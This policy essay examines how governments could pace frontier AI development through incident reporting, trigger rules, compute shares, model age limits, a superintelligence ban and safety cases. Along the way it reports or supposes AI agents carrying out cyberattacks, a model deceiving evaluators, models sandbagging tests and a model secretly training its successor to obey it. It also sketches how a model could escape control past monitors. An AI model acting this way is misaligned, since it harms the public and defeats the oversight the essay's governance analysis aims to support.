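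Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a bigger lead would make anyone in Washington willing to slow down. When she visited, several people told her that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how big a lead would be enough. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", a goal that doesn't specify when the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down.

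Qian thinks that fear determines how large a lead over China the United States is said to need, and that people keep finding new Chinese strengths to fear. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people also cite those who have gone home as a Chinese strength. Trump's behaviour fits her argument. When he and Xi agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

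A government could guard against this by deciding in advance what share of its lead it is willing to give up. In Amodei's example, that share is six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter. A quarter of a nine-month lead is a little over two months, longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic has delayed its next model. Officials would need a measure of the lead that both sides of the domestic argument accepted, and would have to estimate what Chinese developers had built but not yet released.

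Others think no lead will be long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the 24 months Anthropic hopes for. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

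## What can governments do before they know enough to set limits?

A government that isn't ready to slow AI development can still collect information and prepare powers to use later, with little effect on the country's lead. Most existing laws of this kind require developers to disclose what they are doing.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Frontier developers must report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from models they use in-house. The EU AI Act instead covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its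 term for frontier models.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum fine | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
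| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines since August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and begin annual audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

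The state fines are small. New York cut its planned maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is less than 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion. The state fines for failing to report an incident also apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, so a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little has to report incidents but faces no such fine if it doesn't.

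The narrow definition of an incident is a bigger weakness. Under the state laws, loss of control over a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces) count as incidents only if someone is injured or killed. Other harm counts if it is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to judge.

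The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Even so, the Institute for Progress (IFP) concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU AI Office, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that Europe was partly lucky. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. The main attacker was also an internal model, and the Act may not cover internal models. OpenAI's duty to report was clearer because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public during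 the incident, also took part. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require developers to report specific observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone was harmed. Neither developers nor officials would then need to estimate catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting them by not looking.

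Officials may learn little even from a prompt report. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation. AISI needed 87 days and Anthropic's cooperation to investigate Mythos 5, and still could not fully explain its behaviour. New York's office will be able to issue regulations requiring more information after an incident. California has no authority to warn other developers that they are exposed to the same failure. The public gets only anonymised annual summaries, which California must begin publishing by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

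### Whistleblowers

If a developer fails to notice an incident or hides it, officials may have to rely on its employees to learn about it. California and Illinois protect staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, safety staff can go to state or federal authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations in good faith. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section.

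Whistleblower protection works best when the employee can point to a broken rule. To be protected, a researcher who merely thinks that a model is becoming hard to control must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. Whistleblowing reduces secrecy, but officials still need the expertise to judge whether a warning is right.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare now to regulate AI so that they keep their options open, an approach they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI may transform society within about a decade, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some regulation. They also assume that capable institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may start too late. They reject leaving safety to the market because competition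 leads companies to spend too little on it. Strict precaution could drive developers abroad, and they think it gives little guidance on what to regulate. Preparation mostly costs public money, which they think a government should gladly spend.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies want something similar. In a July 2026 letter, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP examined the letter's claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that preparing to pace it is a good response. It found empirical support for the first claim. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time.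 IFP thought the other two claims were plausible but hard to measure.

IFP's answer is a list of 23 recommendations. Each is meant to target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the use of existing AI, be worthwhile even if the danger never appears, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and create no powers that are likely to be misused. Five of the recommendations show what preparation could make possible:

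- Companies would publish how far AI has taken over their own research, for instance how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. Congress could then decide whether recursive self-improvement had gone far enough to need a limit.
- CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, over seven times its present budget, and place staff inside frontier companies. The government could then decide whether a warning was serious without relying on the developer's word.
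- CAISI would write guidelines on unacceptable risks in automated research and how to respond to them. In a crisis, the president could choose a prepared response instead of improvising one.
- Government and industry would develop ways to check what AI chips are being used for, which would let Washington decide whether to sign an agreement with China that limited only the most dangerous work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that barely 50 people worldwide work on this technology by some optimistic counts.
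- Agencies would agree on how to protect model weights from theft and test the methods in a government facility. A later government could then consider a slowdown with less fear that China would steal the leading model in the meantime.

The first recommendation is weaker than it looks, because IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily and would reserve legal duties for information about how they manage risks. But Congress would need to know how automated the research is before it could set a limit, and a company that is ahead has good reason to keep this secret. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further by proposing that developers share measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI, and that outside assessors certified by CAISI check them.

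OpenAI also wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline would limit delays for American companies, but if CAISI were underfunded, models would be released without being evaluated. OpenAI has an interest in the proposal because the federal law it wants would override state laws on the same risks.

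Publishing research details could help Chinese developers. IFP thinks this risk is manageable because leading companies in both countries probably already know the general technical facts, but IFP would keep some new breakthroughs out of public reports.

### Trigger rules

A trigger rule sets out in advance what will happen if a specified capability or incident appears. The state laws already contain such rules, but the companies write them. A large developer must adopt a framework that sets thresholds at which it thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk and describes the safeguards it will apply. It must follow that framework or face a fine, but it may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Officials therefore cannot punish a developer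 for writing a weak framework.

IFP wants CAISI to draw up thresholds for automated AI research, with advice from companies and outside experts. If a developer crossed one, the government would consider ways to move people and computing power out of the riskiest research and into safety work, defences or new uses of existing AI. People who think AI will never automate research could accept such a rule because they expect it never to apply, while those who expect automation next year would get a plan. But crossing a threshold would only require officials to consider acting, so they would still have to argue about a slowdown when delay could do the most harm.

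To apply a capability trigger, officials need a test that they and the developers both trust, and they have to run it on internal models as well as public ones. They also have to set the trigger low enough to allow for their own delays. Suppose researchers judge that danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. If officials need three months to confirm a result and act, that length will grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in the meantime, so the trigger should be about 60 hours.

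If AI then speeds up its own development and the doubling time falls to two months, the figure will grow by a factor of 2.8 during the same delay. With a trigger of 60 hours, AI would reach about 170 hours before anyone acted. The trigger should have been about 35 hours. So a threshold based on today's rate of progress is likely to fail if progress accelerates, which is when it would matter most.

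Models can also underperform on tests, and a developer can avoid a bad result by not running the test. SB 53 already has the second problem, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the internal risk assessments they carry out, and a company can disclose less by doing fewer assessments.

Triggers based on incidents are easier to apply because officials can check computer records to see what an agent did. However, officials can act only after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable for cyberattacks, where small incidents often come before large ones, but not for an engineered pandemic, where the first incident could be catastrophic.

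### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change, so they put institutional reform and societal resilience first. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. It includes fixing software flaws quickly, detecting new diseases early and keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack.

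Resilience measures suit governments that lack technical expertise and compete with rival states. A health official can judge a disease-monitoring system without understanding frontier models, and building one does not slow American developers. Better defences also protect against harm from Chinese models, stolen models and models anyone can download, none of which American regulators can easily control.

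Defences work only if there is time to prepare them. IFP describes a danger as "offense-dominant" when defences cannot be ready in time. Companies can often fix a software flaw within days, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. AI models can already design working virus genomes. If automated research produced a jump in capability like Mythos every week, software defences might not keep up either. Stronger hospitals and power grids also would not stop a company from gaining enormous power with an internal model that nobody else had.

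The case for putting resilience first depends on how AI would cause harm. If the harm comes from businesses, governments and criminals using AI, slow adoption gives society time to adapt. But a model that escapes its developer's control could cause harm without anyone adopting it, so slow adoption may not provide that time.

### Will anyone use the option?

California is developing AI regulatory powers that it does not yet have. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed tougher AI rules in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to work on new ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations, published in November, include independent testing throughout a model's development and powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework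 is getting even stronger*).

On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could begin administrative work before the bills pass. That could save time, but Newsom is about to leave office. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, writes that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call a special session, whose laws could take effect immediately. Becerra has promised "real shutdown authority", but the Legislature still has to pass it.

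Preparation can also become a way to put off a decision, as Britain's decade of study suggests, because officials can nearly always find a reason to wait for better evidence. Using a power for the first time is also slow, because companies will dispute its definitions and may challenge it in court. If this took six months, between a third and two-thirds of a 9-to-18-month takeoff period would pass before the power worked.

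Governments could pilot restrictions early. For example, a government could cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to capability research, setting the limit slightly above the present level and letting the rule expire after six months. The cap would hardly slow anyone, but companies would have to agree on how to count research, officials would learn to check the figures, and any lawsuits would start before an emergency. A compulsory two-week halt in training would teach officials more, because they would have to confirm that training had stopped. It would use up at most two weeks of a lead of about seven months.

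There are good objections to a pilot. Winter and Bullock worry that governments that act early will lock in badly designed rules, and an expiry date helps only if legislators let the rule expire. IFP warns against creating regulatory powers that a later government could misuse. Companies also have no reason to evade a cap that costs them nothing, so a successful pilot would not prove that a strict cap would work. A pilot would still reveal faulty definitions and missing records while mistakes did little harm, especially if officials could check compliance by counting.

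## Which limits can be enforced without judging a model's danger?

A fixed limit is a rule that officials enforce by counting or measuring something, such as chips, days or dollars, without deciding whether a model is dangerous. Experts still have to choose the number, but they do so in advance. If the law allows a company to use 5% of its computing power for research and an inspector finds it using 40%, the inspector does not need to know whether the research is risky.

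Fixed limits also make favouritism easier to detect. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power applies to all frontier companies alike, so a government cannot use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could bribe officials to overlook a breach, but its computer records would still show the breach. If it bribed someone to call its model safe, the dishonesty would be much harder to prove. This partly answers Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

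### Who has to obey?

Most frontier AI laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide who is covered. Amodei's June proposal for compulsory testing also uses a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses the problems with this measure. California's present threshold of 10²⁶ calculations also appeared in SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill's supporters wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research suggested that models above the threshold were especially dangerous. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by reasoning for longer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

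Counting the calculations is also hard. A regulator has to decide whether to include the computing power another model used to generate training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after its release, every answer it gives might count as training. And if a covered model designs a more efficient successor, the successor might need too little computing power for the law to apply. This last problem would get worse as AI became better at AI research, which is when the law would matter most. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that states may settle these questions differently, and that companies will have a reason to stay just below the limit.

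One proposal would regulate companies instead of models, selecting them by a measure such as annual spending on AI research or on computing power. Only five to ten American firms would qualify. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly. The law would apply to everything the AI companies did, including how they protected their technical secrets and whether they watched for sabotage by their own staff. It would also cover models still in training, when nobody could yet tell how dangerous they would be.

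Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a revenue test misses well-funded start-ups that sell little. A spending test covers those start-ups but may miss a company that cheaply builds a near-frontier model by distilling someone else's. It also requires a definition of AI research and a rule for adding up spending across subsidiaries. A law could reduce these gaps by covering any company that exceeds either a spending threshold or a training threshold.

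Le Pogam also objects that when regulation targets companies with large legal teams, those companies get to write the rules and keep others out. A high spending threshold would spare small companies the paperwork, but the largest would still have the most influence over the drafting.

### Limits on computing power

The simplest limit the AI Futures Project proposes is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models used only in-house. Companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers. They would still earn revenue, and the public would still have chatbots, but nobody could train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this with almost no preparation.

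An official would need to check that the chips were either serving customers or switched off. Companies could prepare by generating training data before the pause began, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so they would quickly recover some of the lost progress afterwards. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap. It expects China to catch up with a halted United States in about a year, so the pause could not last long without an agreement.

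A longer-lasting version would let some research continue. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors with employee-level access would compare what the company reported with what its chips were doing. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

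Developers could abuse the customer share. For example, a developer could sell computing time to a friendly data firm, which would use the developer's model to write and grade millions of programming exercises and then sell them back. This would count as serving a customer, but it would also produce training material for the developer's next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on records of their customers' use. An auditor could check purchases and training data, though this takes more skill than adding up chip-hours.

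The safety share is hard to enforce because most research improves both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far better than an official which it is doing. Requiring companies to publish the research would avoid disputes over how to classify it. A company would have little reason to spend its safety share on capability research, because it would pay the full cost and then give the results to its competitors. Officials would mainly have to check that the work had been published.

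Requiring too much publication would make the safety research less useful, because companies would not run experiments on their newest methods if they had to reveal them. Foreign rivals could also read the published work, so auditors would help Chinese developers if they insisted on publishing every capability finding. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and auditors would decide on further exceptions. It suggests starting at 5%, a share small enough that spending it all on capabilities would do little harm, and rising to 25% once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress.

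For its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that the published research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. Companies would in effect have 10% for capability research. Gan's formula for the takeoff period, which starts from companies using 50%, gives an idea of the effect:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/10) × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 5.09.

A fivefold cut in research computing lengthens the takeoff period *T* from 18 months to about 28. The extra ten months are useful, but they are longer than America's present lead.

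### Keeping new models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project's alternative to these shares is an age limit. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train new models as fast as they liked and sell them immediately. If a company finished a model every four months, its researchers would be using one that was two or three generations old.

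The nine months would give people time to find out whether a model was trying to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public would also get each model before the company's own researchers, who now get it first. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development could accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow hardly anyone.

Amodei proposes a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models and may lengthen it. The wait begins when training ends and applies to each model that advances the frontier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

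Suppose a company finishes a model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. If all research stopped for 90 days after each model, the cycle would take 210 days, and the company would finish fewer than two models a year instead of three.

But research would continue during the wait, because the company could keep using its previous model. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In the 90-day wait, the company would do work that would have taken 60 days with the new model. The remaining work takes another 60 days at full speed, so the cycle lasts 150 days instead of 120, and the 90-day wait delays the next model by only 30 days.

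If research goes *r* times as fast with the new model, a wait of *w* days causes a delay of

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*),

provided the company cannot finish the successor before the wait ends.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
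| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

Today's delays would probably be near the top of the table. According to METR, AI caused most of the recent doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic released several models in that time, so each model must have contributed much less than a doubling.

The wait matters more if AI takes over the research. Suppose a company could build a successor in 30 days with its newest model but would need 90 days with the previous one. A 90-day wait would then triple the cycle from 30 days to 90. The design's main attraction is that it slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most, without requiring officials to detect when that happens.

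Besides checking dates, auditors would have to look at what a new model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Training a successor clearly counts, but repairing a database that the research team shares with the sales department is a less clear case. Anthropic exempts safety work, so auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety work, the same problem the safety share raises. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring but would drop them if companies abused them. A company could also start using a nearly finished model before its official completion date, unless the law covered models in training.

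If a law copied Anthropic's phrase about models that advance the frontier, someone would also have to measure which models did so, and a company just behind the leader might escape the wait altogether. American companies are so close together that an exempt follower could overtake the leader during its 90-day wait. A threshold based on company spending would bind both. Amodei would also let a qualified agency extend the wait. That might be wise if testers found something alarming, but it would again require an official to judge the model's danger.

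In the example with a 150-day cycle, American developers would make about 292 days' progress in a year. They would lose roughly two and a half months to China each year, or about a third of a seven-month lead, if China neither adopted the rule nor slowed down for lack of American models to copy. The nine-month age limit would set them back more. With China seven to nine months behind, American researchers would be using models roughly as good as China's best, and would have to rely on their advantage in chips to stay ahead. Unless American companies kept their newest models from Chinese customers, a Chinese developer could use an American model for AI research months before the company that made it could.

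### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bill contains one fixed limit, a pause on developing any system trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the pause would apply to models well behind the frontier.

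The pause has no fixed end date and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies would also need a federal charter and have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Setting this up could easily take longer than the year in which China might catch up. The bill requires the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not wait for them. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, object to this.

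The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence requires far more judgement than the pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition in the bill they unveiled three weeks later required AI to exceed human ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A model that only matched people at most tasks would be illegal under the first wording and perhaps legal under the second. Regulators have no agreed test for either, and they can hardly run an experiment to see whether a model could disempower humanity.

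The bill tries to stop development before that point by banning "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, including six that the bill lists. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the capacity to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

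Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that this would outlaw today's frontier models. The sponsors' own press release described current models as able to automate research and hack into computers. The evidence mostly supports him. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and Mythos 5 acted deceptively in AISI's July test.

If Schlangen is right, officials would not need to judge much, but the bill would ban far more than Casar suggests when he says that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". If he is wrong, someone has to decide how much acceleration is "great" and what "could lead to" superintelligence, and researchers disagree about both. On Schlangen's broad reading, the bill also gives up the protection against favouritism, because prosecutors choose whom to charge when nearly every developer is breaking the law. Some violations carry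 up to 20 years in prison, and according to Schlangen, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The bill is in committee in both chambers. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump would still have to sign it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. An age limit could provide a definition that officials can check. A company would break the law if it used a model for AI research before the model reached the minimum age.

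### How fixed limits fail

Computing power and model age are proxies for a danger nobody can measure directly. A proxy can be accurate when legislators choose it and become misleading later. If total computing power grows as fast as in Gan's model, after about 20 months a 5% research share would amount to as much computing power as a 50% share does now, so the company could return to its starting level while obeying the same rule throughout. An absolute cap on research computing would not loosen over time, but it would reduce the lead more each year if Chinese developers kept adding chips.

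Training-compute thresholds can become too broad as well as too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a regulator with few experts would waste those experts' time on such models. Letting the regulator update the threshold solves this only if it has the expertise that a fixed threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

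The AI Futures Project's proposal for computing shares has the same problem. The government would regularly measure capabilities, perhaps with Epoch's index and some secret tests, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI tools to search the company's work for signs of cheating. This work requires specialists, though they don't have to judge how dangerous the model is.

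Companies also put more effort into whatever the law does not count. If research computing is scarce, they have more reason to find methods that need less of it, as Chinese developers did under export controls. When the limit ends, a company could combine those methods with the chips that had been serving customers, and its research could advance faster than before. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for long international agreements, but a domestic limit lasting a year or two would cause a milder form of the problem.

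The most serious weakness of limiting capability research to a constant share of computing power is that most of the delay comes while models are relatively weak. If the share is 10% instead of 50%, the first half of Gan's takeoff takes about 24.5 months instead of 15, but the second half, when models are most dangerous, takes about 3.7 months instead of three.

Extra time early on is still useful if companies cannot yet protect their models from theft, because they can improve security before building more dangerous ones. But researchers would learn more from extra time with stronger models, which could also help with safety work. The AI Futures Project projects that the nine-month age limit would allow faster progress than the computing shares while capabilities are low and slower progress once they are high, so the age limit is better for this purpose. A government could also lower the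 research share in steps as models improved, though it would have to measure the improvement.

No version of these limits depends on what a particular model does. Suppose a company catches its model secretly training a successor to obey the model instead of people. The company could keep the model running and still comply with a 5% research share. The AI Futures Project wants such a company to withdraw the model until it has a remedy. The Project would therefore eventually replace fixed limits with a legal maximum for risk, which requires someone to estimate that risk.

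## Can developers be made to prove that they are safe enough?

To stop companies from running models they have caught misbehaving, a regulator could require them to show that each model is safe enough before anyone uses it. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways already ask for this in a document called a safety case.

### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The developer makes a claim, for example that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing 1,000 or more deaths. It describes the setting in which the claim holds, including who can use the model, which safeguards are running and when the case expires. An argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence supports each smaller claim. The developer has to explain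 why a model that passes the recommended tests is safe, not just report that it ran them.

The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to rule out the danger, using knowledge and staff that the reviewer lacks.

Buhl and colleagues write that an AI developer could argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. They expected early safety cases to rely on the first argument, because tests of dangerous capabilities already existed. That argument fails once models are capable of serious harm, and models such as Claude Mythos Preview have probably reached that point in hacking. In 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting the other arguments.

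### A short example

Suppose a developer wants 500 of its researchers to use a new, unreleased model for three months. A very short safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

- Setting: 500 researchers use the model for coding and experiments until 31 March. It has no open internet access and cannot change the software that monitors it.
- Claim: the chance that the model escapes the company's control in that time is below 0.1%.
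- Argument: the model could escape only by copying its weights out of the network, corrupting the training of its successor, or persuading an employee to help. In each case a monitor would notice the attempt, and staff would switch the model off in time.
- Evidence: the monitor caught 98 of 100 attempts that testers planted in ordinary work. In surprise drills, staff switched the model off within ten minutes.
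- Expiry: the case lapses early if the model gets new tools or anyone catches it hiding its actions.

A good reviewer would object that nothing shows there are only three ways to escape. People wrote the planted attempts, and the model may be better at hiding sabotage than they are. The claim also depends on how likely the model is to try. If the monitor misses 2% of attempts and one missed attempt is enough, the claim holds only if that likelihood is below 5%, and the developer has offered no evidence about it.

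California, New York and the EU's code of practice call for developers to report on the risks of using their AI models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers use these reports to argue that a model is safe whenever they start using one in-house that is substantially more capable or riskier. Neither California nor New York makes the developer wait for an official to accept the argument.

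### What the state still has to judge

Someone has to decide how safe is safe enough, and a legislature can do so without technical knowledge because the question is how much risk the public will accept. Google DeepMind published a safety case for internal use of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without defining the "severe harm" it was ruling out, and has said elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

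Judging whether the argument holds does take expertise. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good at stealth as the best humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Barrett and colleagues replied that severe harm doesn't require great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike got past ordinary checks without anyone hiding it, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal" use meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and they considered the tests only weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

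The reviewers judged the document by the standards for a real deployment decision, though they didn't know whether DeepMind had used it for one. They called it unusually explicit and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field. Six people working about a day a week for three months found these problems with little help from DeepMind, which is encouraging for a regulator with a small expert staff.

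### How good are company risk reports?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. Employees had to say whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest probability they could choose was "under 50%". Five employees at first gave other answers. After Anthropic followed up, four chose "under 50%" and one never answered directly.

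METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a scientific field. A regulator deciding before release would not have had the evidence from public use.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its filters against help with bioweapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026)). The company revised an earlier risk rating after it found the gap, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But any safety case that assumed the filters covered everyone would have been wrong for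 eleven months, and a reviewer who read only the safety case would not have known.

Other companies may well do worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The institute is a campaigning organisation, so it is not a neutral judge.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI companies have misunderstood safety cases. When engineers judge whether a jet engine is safe, they rely on the decisions they made throughout its design as well as its final tests. AI companies mostly start their safety cases after the model exists, so they risk producing what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

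Starting the review early would also save time. METR's review took from 6 March to 27 April. If every model had to wait that long before internal use, each wait would shorten the United States' lead of about seven months by up to seven weeks. Reviewers who followed the work from the beginning could do much of the review while the model was still training.

### Rules or principles for a weak regulator?

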